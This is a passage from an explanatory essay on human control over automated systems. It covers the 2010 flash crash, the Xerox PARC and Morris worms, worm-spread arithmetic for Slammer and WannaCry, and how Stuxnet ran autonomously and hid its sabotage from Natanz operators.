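The regulators began their account with the mutual fund company's program. CME objected, pointing out that the program's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the E-Minis traded that day and less than 9 percent of the volume while it was running. But volume is a poor measure here because so much of it came from traders passing the same contracts around. The sale was worth $4.1 billion, while the offers waiting in the order book totaled $2.65 billion.

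CME still had a point. Other fundamental sellers sold nearly 49,000 contracts during the fall, more than the program did, and the price later rose while the program was selling at its fastest. A large careless sale was probably necessary for a crash at that moment, but not sufficient. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he issued as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit", although he too described the market going into shock when the big sale began.

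Much of the public blamed high-frequency trading. In a survey that June, over 80 percent of American retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a primary contributor. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this by comparing how the 16 fast accounts managed their holdings on 6 May and on the three days before. On all four days these traders tended to reduce their holdings by about half a percent each second, and the researchers found no significant change while prices were falling. They remark that nobody could identify the day of the crash from a chart of those holdings.

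The researchers concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. These traders and the ordinary market makers were too small to prevent it. High-frequency traders rarely held more than 4,000 contracts and market makers held at most about half as many, while sellers were trying to unload about 34,000 more than longer-term buyers would take.

In the 2014 version of their paper, however, Kirilenko and colleagues also argued that fast traders made the fall worse. Suppose only 100 offers to buy remain at 1,000.00. Fast traders can see that the price is about to drop, so they sell 100 contracts to those last buyers and immediately offer to buy 100 at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back a quarter of a point cheaper and make $1,250 (0.25 × $50 × 100). The slower market makers who bought at 1,000.00 take the loss. In a calm market this moves the price a few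 milliseconds early, but the researchers argue that in a falling market it makes market making so costly that cautious firms withdraw.

In the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made 34 percent of all sales to waiting buyers, but 55 percent of such sales in the last 100 contracts before a price drop. On 6 May the second figure was only 39 percent, so the evidence that selling just before price drops drove the crash itself is weaker. In the abstract of the final version of their paper, published in 2017, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues report only that high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

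That finding is a partial defence at best, because traders who behave the same way every day can still do more harm when the market is under stress. Other researchers are also unlikely to be able to check the result, as Kirilenko and colleagues admit, because the records are confidential and the CFTC later closed them to academics.

Another dispute is over whether anyone could have seen the crash coming. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara devised a measure called VPIN, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading. It divides trading into blocks of equal volume and measures how one-sided each block is. If buyers initiate 200 of the 1,000 trades in a block and sellers the other 800, the imbalance is 0.6, while an even split gives 0. A high average over recent blocks suggests that some traders have information others lack, which gives market makers a reason to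 leave the market. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) recounts that the three found VPIN captured this growing danger before the crash.

Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko examined VPIN and disagreed. They found that it reached its record high after the crash, not before. They also attributed most of its power to predict turbulence to a mechanical link with trading intensity. If they are right, a supervisor watching VPIN that afternoon would have had little useful warning.

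Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, found what they call "suggestive evidence" that arbitrage between markets broke down. When that happens, a large seller in one market can sell only to the buyers already there, which is extremely costly. This seems to conflict with the regulators' interviews, in which arbitrage firms reported buying E-Minis and selling shares during the fall. Both accounts can be true if arbitrage continued but fell short of what the seller needed. The regulators thought that prices in the last seconds of the fall were moving too fast for arbitrageurs to buy enough.

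INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* compares the paper's early signs of a crash to the mild first waves of an earthquake, which arrive seconds before the destructive ones. A few seconds' warning could trigger an automatic trading pause, but it would be little use to a person who had to work out what it meant.

In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the E-Mini market. He had practised spoofing, placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept them, to make other traders think many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty the following year. The CFTC alleged that his orders on 6 May had contributed to the imbalance in the order book. They may well have, but he had spoofed on many other days without a crash, and he switched off his program that afternoon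 shortly before the steepest part of the fall. His orders were probably one of several sources of pressure on the market.

### Control by traders, exchanges and regulators

Most of the traders had effective control over their own firm's money, which was what they were there to protect. The high-frequency traders kept their holdings within the usual limits as prices fell. The share-trading firms' programs paused as intended, and people then chose how much risk to take. The mutual fund company did worse. It could presumably have stopped its program at any time during those 20 minutes, but it had set the program to sell regardless of price, and it kept selling through the lowest point of the day.

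This control did not amount to control of the market. HackerNoon's *How Trading Algorithms Can Trigger Flash Crashes* describes simulations in which market makers limit how much they hold. Each limit may look proper to the firm that sets it, but in a stressed market, a firm that reaches its limit sells to another firm, which then reaches its own. This hot-potato effect can lead to a crash. Telling each firm to be more careful could make this worse, since firms with lower limits could absorb even less.

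CME controlled the E-Mini better than any person could have, because it had written a suitable rule beforehand. That rule did not apply to shares, which traded on many exchanges at once. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trade in a share whose price was moving too fast, but other exchanges went on trading the same share at full speed. In their preliminary report, the CFTC and SEC noted that some people thought the slowdown had attracted buyers and softened the fall, while others thought it had sent impatient sellers to exchanges with fewer buyers.

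In the minutes before 2:40, two other exchanges had stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca. The rules allowed this when an exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond. The precaution was sensible for the two exchanges' customers, but it may have cut sellers off from buyers waiting on Arca.

The regulators had the widest authority, but it was divided between two agencies, and they had the least timely information. Trading took place in microseconds, while firms and exchanges kept their records in different formats and partly by hand. The regulators' staff called reconstructing even a few hours of trading "an enormous undertaking". The steepest part of the E-Mini's fall lasted about four and a half minutes. According to the dates in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the preliminary findings took 12 days and the final ones nearly five months.

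A regulator could have called a halt without the full explanation, just as Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without finding the old code. But an official would have had to recognise within a few minutes that the fall was more than a reaction to bad news from Europe. In a real financial crisis, stopping every market could also trap people who urgently needed to sell, so an official who was unsure would have had good reason to wait.

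The crash may not have seriously harmed the market as a whole. The main indexes closed about 3 percent down, and Kirilenko and colleagues think such events probably have little effect on how well markets allocate resources and risk. But the crash did seriously harm investors who sold at half price and whose trades the exchanges let stand.

Nobody could have protected that investor by supervising the whole market, because nobody had both a timely view of all of it and the authority to stop it. A pause covering every exchange might have helped, and within weeks the SEC announced automatic halts for individual shares in the S&P 500. The control claim requires more than human involvement, though Mindell could fairly point out that people were involved at every stage, from choosing the fund's settings to deciding when to start buying again. Knight needed better-prepared staff, but in May 2010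 even perfectly prepared staff at every firm would have been protecting their own firms, many by leaving the market.

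## Worms that spread without a supervisor

Every trading program in the flash crash had an owner who could switch it off, but a worm's author may have no list of its copies and no connection to them. The copies run on computers whose owners never agreed to run them and often don't know they are there. By contrast, researchers wrote the first programs called worms to do useful work and ran them on their own network, but they still lost control of one overnight.

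### The worms at Xerox PARC

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California. The center had more than 100 Alto computers on one network, and many of them stood idle at night. The researchers wanted programs that could spread across the idle machines and give them back in the morning.

Each worm was a single computation running on several machines at once. The part on each machine, called a segment, stored the number of machines the whole worm should occupy. The segments sent one another regular status reports. When one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed, found an idle machine and copied the program there. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and another telephoned people at a time they had chosen.

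The name "worm" comes from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which nobody can kill a "tapeworm" program without demolishing the network. The PARC worms were much more restricted. An Alto would load a worm only if the machine was idle and its own software accepted the request, so a worm could not take a machine away from someone who was using it. The worms also contained no code for writing to a local disk, which protected users' files.

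One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines to test how it maintained itself. In the morning they found dozens of machines apparently crashed. If anyone restarted the usual idle program on one of them, the worm loaded itself onto the machine within moments and crashed it again. The researchers never established the cause, but they suspected that a copy had become corrupted in transit between machines. Each new segment then failed as it started, so the worm was still one segment short and searched for another machine. Nobody could tell which computers still held working segments, and some of the Altos were in locked rooms.

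The researchers stopped the worm with a special message they had provided for in advance. They sent it over the network, and it made every segment halt, whatever else the segment was doing. The worm left 100 dead machines around the building.

Shoch and Hupp had not predicted the failure, and the machines had already crashed by the time they noticed it. But the Altos had been idle and needed only a restart, so if control means preventing serious harm, the researchers kept it. They could do so because they had built in a stop message, out of what they call an "ill-formed but very real concern". They were also lucky that the corruption did not damage the part of the program that received this message, because then sending it would have had no effect.

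A worm could also grow beyond its limits without any corruption. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and someone disconnects the cable in the middle. Each segment stops receiving messages from the other, treats it as failed and starts a replacement on another machine. When the cable is reconnected, the worm occupies four machines instead of two, even though every segment has followed its instructions.

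Shoch and Hupp responded by making the segments exchange more information and shut down if they kept having trouble receiving messages from the others. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could automatically shrink or stop a worm that grew beyond set limits. After the initial tests, their worms ran without trouble until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

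### What Robert Morris meant to release

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm began spreading across the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, laboratories and government sites. *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, a later retrospective by Spafford, calls it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems. The worm got into machines by exploiting flaws in widely used network software, guessing passwords, and using arrangements that let users move between computers without typing a password.

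Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the worm. The fullest account of his intentions is in *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction. According to the court, he wanted to show that security on computer networks was inadequate. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and attract no attention. He released it from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell.

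Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who helped fight the worm, was more cautious about Morris's motive. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991), written before the trial, dismisses the theories then circulating, from a failed experiment to revenge on Morris's father, as speculation. Spafford thought the code supported only two conclusions. It contained nothing that would deliberately damage a computer, and its author was unlikely to have meant it to stay small, because it had no mechanism to halt its own spread.

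The court's account agrees with both of Spafford's conclusions. The worm spread to many machines, as Morris expected, but he had also expected it to do so without attracting attention, and it did not.

### The one-in-seven rule

A worm that keeps copying itself onto the same computer will eventually use up that computer's memory and processing time. Morris knew this, so he programmed each arriving copy to check whether the computer already had one. But he worried that administrators would protect their machines with a program that falsely answered yes, so, according to the Second Circuit, he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven when the answer was yes. Spafford reads the code slightly differently and says that one copy in seven became "immortal" and never checked for others.

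Either way, the rule works only if copies rarely arrive at the same machine. Spafford records that one computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 attempts to infect it between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If 225 copies had reached a vulnerable machine and the check had worked perfectly, about 32 of them would have stayed:

225 ÷ 7 ≈ 32

Eichin and Rochlis (1989) report in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that their team at MIT took the program apart and found timing errors in the check. If several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds of each other, some failed to register and could never be told to stop. On a slow machine, the check could time out before it finished. A copy that lost the check still worked through part of its password list before quitting.

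These faults reinforced one another because extra copies slowed the machine, which made the check fail more often and let in more copies. A machine with many copies also spread the worm faster. At the University of Utah, the load on one machine reached 100 within about an hour of infection, compared with a normal night-time load below 10. Princeton University's main computer crashed.

Morris also counted on shutdowns as a safeguard. The worm would disappear from a computer whenever someone shut the machine down, which usually happened every week or two. That might have been enough if machines had picked up an extra copy only now and then, but they picked up dozens overnight.

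His mistake also exposed the worm. At Berkeley, two programmers found it soon after it arrived because their machine was unusually busy. Eichin and Rochlis consider reinfection critical to the worm's "failure", since it drew attention and provoked a response. A version with a working check would have been closer to what Morris intended and harder to notice. Computer experts told Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), that a slightly improved program could have stayed hidden for weeks while altering files.

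### The warning that arrived two days late

When Morris saw how fast the worm was multiplying, he called Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m., about ten and a half hours after the worm first ran, Sudduth sent an anonymous message to a mailing list that many network administrators read. He warned that "there may be a virus loose on the internet," gave three brief steps for stopping it, and said he hoped it was a hoax.

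One of the steps in the message concerned a flaw that, as far as Eichin and Rochlis knew, nobody fighting the worm had yet identified. But the warning got stuck at a computer that relayed mail between networks, which was down for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay at 20 hours, plus another 6 before the message reached MIT. The routing record they reproduce suggests a longer delay, since it shows the message arriving at 5:59 on Saturday morning, more than two days after Sudduth sent it. By then the defenders had worked out the remedy themselves.

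The worm's copies had overloaded computers that carried mail, though the worm had not attacked the mailing list itself. Administrators had then switched off mail because they knew the worm was using it to spread. Eichin and Rochlis call switching off mail "a *serious* mistake". The worm had other ways in, so the shutdown did not keep it out. The shutdown also cut those sites, and others further along the same mail routes, off from instructions for removing the worm.

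### How researchers stopped it

Defenders were slow to recognise the worm, even when the symptoms were obvious. Staff at MIT's Media Lab killed strange processes, assumed that a local program had run out of control, and went out for dinner. The next morning, the machines at Purdue were so overloaded that Spafford couldn't read his mail, which included a warning about the worm. He thought the cause was a recurring hardware fault and asked someone to restart the system.

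Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center had sent the first public alert at about 2:30 a.m. Shortly before 6 a.m., Keith Bostic of the University of California, Berkeley, sent a partial repair for the mail software. He also advised administrators to rename a standard tool that the worm needed to install itself. Renaming the tool blocked the worm however it got in, including by routes that nobody had found yet.

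Many administrators made only the mail repair, and the worm came back. Spafford's colleagues at Purdue discovered this on Thursday afternoon. He writes that people at Berkeley and MIT had known for over 12 hours that the mail repair was not enough, but nobody had publicised it. A Berkeley researcher explained another of the worm's routes that morning in a message that his colleagues didn't read until much later. When two people at Purdue worked out the same route, a mail fault kept their explanation from leaving the university.

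That evening the Purdue group confirmed that a small, harmless change to a computer's files would keep the worm from installing itself, and Bostic sent out more complete fixes. Groups at MIT and Berkeley translated the worm back into readable code to check it for hidden instructions to destroy data later, and finished on Friday morning. By Friday evening most sites had removed the worm, according to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). A few copies were still trying to spread in early December.

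Nobody was in charge of the response to the worm. The internet consisted of more than 500 separately run networks, and GAO found that no organisation managed the whole. Users who spotted the worm didn't know whom to tell. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice about repairs and had no specialist on site to tell them which advice was reliable. Eichin and Rochlis point out that an administrator who received a repair in the middle of the night also had to decide whether it really came from the person named on it.

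The defenders succeeded mainly because they already knew one another and because some of them stayed connected. The Defense Department cut the links between its own network and the research network for nearly a day, and many sites disconnected themselves entirely. Disconnecting completely kept the worm out of clean machines, but Eichin and Rochlis argue that sites which left the network at the first sign of trouble hurt themselves and everyone else, because they could neither receive fixes nor report what they had learned. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected throughout and were able to exchange their work.

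The government soon set up an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Spafford welcomed it but noted that it was responsible for only two of the networks that made up the internet.

### Where the figure of 6,000 machines comes from

Accounts of the Morris worm often say that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. The number comes from a television interview at MIT on the Thursday evening. Two MIT officials told the crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. Reporters applied MIT's percentage to the whole network:

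10% × 60,000 = 6,000

Eichin and Rochlis, of the MIT team, write that the 10 percent figure was "a pure guess", although it seemed reasonable at the time. Some reports explained where their figure came from, while others just stated that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

Even if the guess was right for MIT, other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. GAO found no official count, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one. It cites a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet and thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. Spafford's statement that the worm affected less than 5 percent of machines also implies fewer than 3,000. None of these figures is a proper measurement, but the lower ones rest on reports from more than one site, so 6,000 is better treated as an upper estimate.

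Estimates of the cost are even vaguer. The same Harvard researcher put it between $100,000 and $10 million. Most of it was staff time, because the worm did not destroy or alter files.

### The arithmetic of a faster worm

The Morris worm spread across the internet in a night. If it went from one machine to 2,000 in about ten hours, it doubled 11 times, or slightly more than once an hour. A person who noticed it an hour late would have found about twice as many infected machines. A later worm could double in under ten seconds, about the time a person takes to read a sentence or two of a warning.

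The standard model for this kind of growth is the logistic equation, which biologists also use for populations with limited room:

dI/dt = r × I × (1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines, N is the number of machines the worm can infect, and r is the rate at which each infected machine infects others when almost all targets are still clean. The left-hand side is the number of new infections per second. At first I is tiny compared with N, so the bracket is close to 1 and the number of infected machines doubles at regular intervals. As I approaches N, most attempts hit machines already infected, so the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

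The usual figures for the Slammer worm of 2003 are 75,000 infected computers and an early doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Going from 1 machine to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings, because 2 multiplied by itself 16 times is 65,536. At a constant rate that would take:

16.2 × 8.5 seconds ≈ 138 seconds, or 2.3 minutes

The logistic equation gives a slightly slower spread because the last machines are the hardest to find. At 138 seconds, the worm has reached only half of the machines.

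| Time since release | Infected machines | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 | 0.02% |
| 60 seconds | 130 | 0.2% |
| 90 seconds | 1,500 | 2% |
| 120 seconds | 14,400 | 19% |
| 150 seconds | 54,900 | 73% |
| 180 seconds | 72,700 | 97% |

These values are calculated for a worm that nothing slows down, not measured from Slammer. On a real network, the copies compete for bandwidth, so the later doublings take longer. This matters much less in the first minute or so, when there are few copies and stopping the worm would do the most good.

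Suppose defenders had a filter that could instantly block all further spread everywhere. They would have to switch it on within 81 seconds of the worm's release to limit infections to 1 percent of vulnerable machines, or within 111 seconds to limit them to 10 percent. One minute after the release, when they would need to be deciding whether to act, only about 130 computers in the world would show any sign of trouble.

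No human team could meet that deadline. Someone would have to notice the first few infections, recognise a new worm, work out how to block it and persuade every network to act, all in less time than the Patriot crew had to judge one radar track. More than nine hours passed between the 1988 worm's first run and Yee's public alert. When a worm spreads too fast for people to respond, a machine would have to start containing it, under rules people had written beforehand.

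People can do more before a worm is released. If a worm picks its targets at random, its growth rate, r, depends on the number of vulnerable machines. If administrators had repaired half of the 75,000 computers in advance, each copy would have needed twice as long to find a victim, so the doubling time would have been 17 seconds. The worm would then have taken about 4.3 minutes to reach half of the remaining machines. The repairs would have protected 37,500 computers and given the rest two more minutes.

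### WannaCry and the person who stopped it

In May 2017, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, interrupted a fast worm called WannaCry, which encrypted the files on the computers it reached and demanded payment to release them. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and it shut down if it got an answer. Hutchins found the address in the code and registered it. From then on, new copies that could reach the address shut down without doing harm.

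Hutchins didn't know at first that registering the address would have this effect, so his success owed as much to luck as to understanding. It also came too late for people whose files WannaCry had already encrypted. But his intervention worked on machines he had never seen and had no authority over. He didn't have to repair each computer or get its owner's cooperation, because every copy of the worm contained the same check.

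WannaCry is a poor model for other worms. Human intervention worked in 2017, as it had at PARC, because of something the author had put into the program beforehand. Authors don't have to include a check like WannaCry's, and the Morris worm had none.

### What the author and the defenders could control

Morris failed both parts of the test for effective control. He could not predict how the worm would behave, because he badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine. He could not correct it either. He learned within hours that something was wrong, while there was still harm to prevent, but he had no way to send instructions to the copies. He could only ask other people to remove them, over a network the worm had clogged.

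Unlike Morris, an administrator had full authority over the computers at one site and could disconnect them, shut them down or repair them. But most administrators did not know what they were dealing with that night. In the terms that Sterz and colleagues use, each administrator had causal power over a small part of the network but very little epistemic access, while Morris had much of the epistemic access and almost no causal power. Sudduth's message was an attempt to give administrators the knowledge they lacked.

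Some administrators did have effective control over their own machines. The worm attacked computers at the University of Pennsylvania 210 times in 12 hours but infected none, because none was vulnerable, and they were protected whether or not anyone was awake. Elsewhere, the worm had usually arrived before anyone knew it existed, so administrators were cleaning up after it rather than preventing harm.

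Nobody had effective control over the network as a whole on the first night. The defenders had largely regained control by Friday, and they deserve credit for doing so in two days with no plan and a failing mail system. It also helped that the worm deleted nothing. If it had erased every disk it reached, most of the damage would have been done before Bostic sent out the first repair.

### Why writing a program does not control its copies

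A programmer can quickly correct a mistake in the original program, but the correction doesn't change copies already running elsewhere, since each one follows the instructions it was made with. After the evening of 2 November, Morris could have rewritten his worm at Cornell without changing what it did to machines at Berkeley.

A program that copies itself is also harder to stop. Knight Capital eventually ended its problem by switching off one faulty router, but a worm can spread again from any surviving copy as long as vulnerable machines remain. If defenders had removed Slammer from 99 percent of its 75,000 machines without repairing the underlying flaw, the remaining 750 copies would, under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, have retaken half of the machines in under a minute. Staff at MIT's Statistics Center faced a slower version of this problem in 1988, when their computers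 kept reinfecting one another despite repeated cleaning.

A worm's copies can also change after its release. Corruption in transit probably produced the runaway worm at PARC, and other people can alter a program on purpose. The MIT team refused to publish its reconstructed code of the Morris worm because someone with little skill could have added a destructive line or two and released it again. Morris would have written most of that program without having planned its worst effects.

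The courts still held Morris responsible. He argued on appeal that the government had to prove he meant to cause damage as well as to enter other people's computers, but the Second Circuit ruled that intending the unauthorised access was enough. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The court treated the release as the decision that counted, which is sensible because it was his last effective one.

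An author can keep some control over a worm by building in a way to reach its copies. Shoch and Hupp did this with their stop message, which worked even on segments in locked rooms. But nobody on their cooperative network wanted to misuse the message. Morris wanted his worm to survive on machines whose owners would want it gone. Any signal that stopped every copy would also have worked for an administrator who discovered it, and he had written the one-in-seven rule to prevent that kind of interference.

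## Stuxnet and autonomy by design

Robert Morris couldn't call back his worm because he hadn't built a way to do it. The makers of Stuxnet, a worm discovered in June 2010, planned from the start for theirs to work without one. They wanted to damage equipment in an Iranian uranium plant whose control computers probably had no internet connection, so they couldn't count on giving orders once a copy was inside. They therefore wrote their decisions into the program beforehand, including what to attack, where to spread and when to stop.

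### The target at Natanz

Natural uranium contains only a small share of the atoms that sustain a chain reaction. Iran's plant at Natanz raises that share by passing uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges, whose rotors spin about 63,000 times a minute. The enriched uranium can fuel power stations or, if the share is high enough, be used in bombs. Small industrial computers called controllers run the plant's valves and motors. They have no screens or keyboards, so engineers program them from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops.

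Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, which the security company last revised in February 2011, describes how the worm used those laptops as a bridge. The worm copied itself between Windows computers until it found one with the Siemens software for programming controllers. If the controllers matched a particular configuration, it changed their instructions and hid the change. Symantec said only that the target was an industrial facility, likely in Iran. Ralph Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial control systems, went further in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) by comparing the code with photographs and film of the Natanz control rooms.

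He distinguishes two versions of Stuxnet. The earlier one raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Someone submitted a sample of it to a public virus-scanning service in 2007. The later one, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. On one run it made them spin about a third too fast for fifteen minutes, and on the next, a month later, it slowed them almost to a standstill and sped them up again.

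Neither version of Stuxnet was designed to wreck the plant in one go. Langner argues that the makers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose not to, because Iranian engineers would soon have found the cause. He thinks they wanted rotors to wear out early without the engineers finding out why.

### Instructions in place of live control

Because the computers that mattered were unlikely to have internet access, Symantec explains, the makers put everything needed for the sabotage into the worm itself. Four kinds of instruction did the work that a person in contact with the worm might otherwise have done:

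- **Recognising the target.** Stuxnet altered a controller only if its configuration matched the one the makers had described. The earlier version then waited for a specific combination of conditions in the plant.
- **Limiting the damage.** The earlier version monitored the centrifuges during an attack and broke off before the damage became catastrophic.
- **Limiting the spread.** The later version moved only between computers that shared a local network or exchanged files on USB sticks. It never tried random internet addresses. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers.
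- **Ending the operation.** Each copy checked the date on the computer it reached, and refused to install itself after 24 June 2012.

Target recognition seems to have worked best. Stuxnet reached computers all over the world, but there is no well-documented case of it damaging equipment at another plant. However, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), some of the computers it infected outside Natanz crashed, which led to its discovery.

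The limits on spreading did not keep the worm near its target. By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60 percent were in Iran, and some 40,000 were elsewhere. The count covers only computers that could contact the makers' servers, so the true total was probably higher.

The USB rule limited how many computers each stick could infect, but not the total number of infections. Suppose one stick infects three computers, and each of those passes the worm to one new stick, which infects three more. After two rounds there are 12 infected computers, and after ten rounds there are more than 88,000, although no stick has infected more than three.

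The restriction to local networks failed to contain Stuxnet because people carry computers between networks. Langner explains that contractors who worked at Natanz connected the same laptops at their other clients' sites. Those clients had other contractors, some of whom logged in to company networks from far away. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller, because the code on the controllers could not copy itself back to a computer. If he is right, the restriction worked as written, but the chain of trusted networks reached around the world.

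It is unclear whether Stuxnet's makers minded the infections outside its target. Symantec calls them "unintentional side-effects" in one place, but in another suggests that the attackers may have accepted them in order to reach the target. Langner thinks it more likely that the makers accepted them, because infected computers sent their names and addresses back to the makers, who evidently wanted to know where the worm had gone.

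The makers had also loosened the limit themselves. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, a study for Symantec, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found that the earlier version spread only through infected project files for the Siemens software. The makers then added more routes, and a version from March 2010 accounted for 69 percent of the 12,000 infections Symantec could trace. Langner infers that the makers had lost access to whoever used to carry the worm in. They would then have needed a worm that could reach the target without help, and such a worm is harder to contain.

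The end date was never really tested, because it fell two years after Stuxnet was discovered, when security companies had long been removing the worm. It was also a limited safeguard. The check that Symantec describes runs when Stuxnet installs itself, so it would prevent new infections but would not by itself restore a controller that the worm had already changed.

### What the makers could still change

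The makers kept some contact with the worm while it spread. Copies with internet access contacted two servers, from which the makers could send new versions. Copies on the same local network also updated one another, so a new version might reach a computer that had never been online. Symantec's inventory of the program includes a routine for uninstalling it from a Windows computer.

None of this reached the controllers, where the sabotage took place. Langner found nothing in Stuxnet that could switch off the code already there. Someone would have had to reprogram the controllers from clean computers, which he says the makers could have arranged only by phoning Natanz or Tehran. The makers could stop sending new attacks but "simply lacked the technical capability" to call off the old ones, so Langner dismisses the debate over whether a president overruled people who wanted to stop the operation.

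Stuxnet's makers lost their remaining contact with it in August 2010, when Iran's telecommunications provider blocked traffic to its two command servers. Symantec had been monitoring that traffic since July and saw reports of new infections from Iran stop on 22 August. It thought the blocking was a more likely explanation than an end to the spread. From then on, Langner writes, Stuxnet was "executing autonomously", as its makers had designed it to do.

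### What the operators saw

Unlike Stuxnet's makers, the operators at Natanz were on site, could shut the equipment down, and had months to act, compared with a minute for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. But Stuxnet was intercepting the signals between the operators and the plant.

The earlier version of the worm stored 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them to the control room until its attack was over. Any software alarm that relied on the same readings would have been no better able to detect the attack than the person watching the screen. Langner published the replay finding in November 2010, and Langner (2011) noted that Symantec's revised dossier verified it.

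The later version of Stuxnet suspended the plant's own control program for up to an hour. Langner points this out to correct the many accounts that say Stuxnet always replayed recorded readings. During the suspension, any display drawing on the controller would have kept showing the last speed from before the attack. Because rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, the frozen number would have looked the same as a correct one.

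Langner thinks the method was crude enough that experienced engineers should have discovered it eventually, if they'd had some reason to suspect the rotor speeds. Staff in the centrifuge hall might even have heard 164 machines slowing down together if they had taken off their ear protection. Like the Crotale crew's infrared camera, that sound would have given them evidence from outside the computer.

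But centrifuges at Natanz often broke. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites a failure rate of up to 10 percent a year, from officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Iran had built a protection system that isolated broken centrifuges and kept the others running. Official Iranian photographs of a presidential visit in 2008 show a screen with two centrifuges marked as out of service, which apparently nobody thought worth hiding. Operators who saw a few more failures than usual could attribute them to ordinary breakage.

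The Natanz operators had no effective control while Stuxnet was active. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, they could have stopped the process but didn't know that they should. More time wouldn't have helped as long as every reading they checked came from the same compromised source. This differs from automation bias, because even a careful operator who compared the screens with the alarms would have found that they agreed.

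### How much damage it did

The damage from Stuxnet remains uncertain. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, acknowledged in November 2010 that a computer worm had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security asked whether Stuxnet had broken 1,000 of them, but its evidence is mixed. Production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed at the higher level, yet it was still far below the centrifuges' design capacity. The plant may have lost many machines and replaced them quickly.

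Ordinary breakage also makes it harder to count the centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed. Langner estimates that Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010, with another 5,000 in stock. At a failure rate of 10 percent, the plant would have lost 400 a year without any sabotage. Langner also points out that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems visible in inspectors' reports from 2009 could have had another cause.

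He nevertheless estimates that Stuxnet set the Iranian programme back by two years. This is hard to check because it depends on how fast production would have grown without the worm. Its makers may have had better information from spies. The public evidence can establish what they programmed the worm to do much more firmly than what it achieved.

### Attribution and delivery

The code also gives little evidence of who wrote it. Stuxnet did not infect a computer if it found a certain number there, and the number can be read as the date 9 May 1979, when Iran executed Habib Elghanian, a prominent member of its Jewish community. Symantec warned against drawing conclusions from this, since the number might be random and attackers would want to implicate someone else.

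The usual attribution of Stuxnet to the United States and Israel rests mainly on journalism. In June 2012, David Sanger of the New York Times published an account based on conversations with officials, who in Langner's view seemed eager to take credit. Zero Day, the journalist Kim Zetter's publication, treats the attribution as settled. It reports that a test in the United States in early 2006 persuaded President George W. Bush to approve the operation, and that a Dutch mole secretly installed Stuxnet on machines in Iran in the autumn of 2007. McDonald and colleagues found that the earlier version was in circulation by that November. The dates are consistent, which makes the story more plausible but doesn't confirm who installed the worm.

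The evidence for the later version is firmer because each copy recorded the computers it had passed through. Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. This supports Langner's account of delivery through contractors, who probably did not know what they were carrying.

In 2026 the security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of a related program called fast16. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* reports that the analysis dated fast16 to 2005, at least five years before Stuxnet. That gap holds only if counted from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Stuxnet was in development by November 2005, so Zero Day is right to call the two programs contemporaries.

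Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) found that the program tampered with software for simulating explosions, showing engineers false results only when the simulated material was as dense as uranium in a detonating bomb. Zero Day presents this as a way of making successful tests look like failures, while Symantec leaves open how the engineers interpreted the results. The target was probably Iran, but David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

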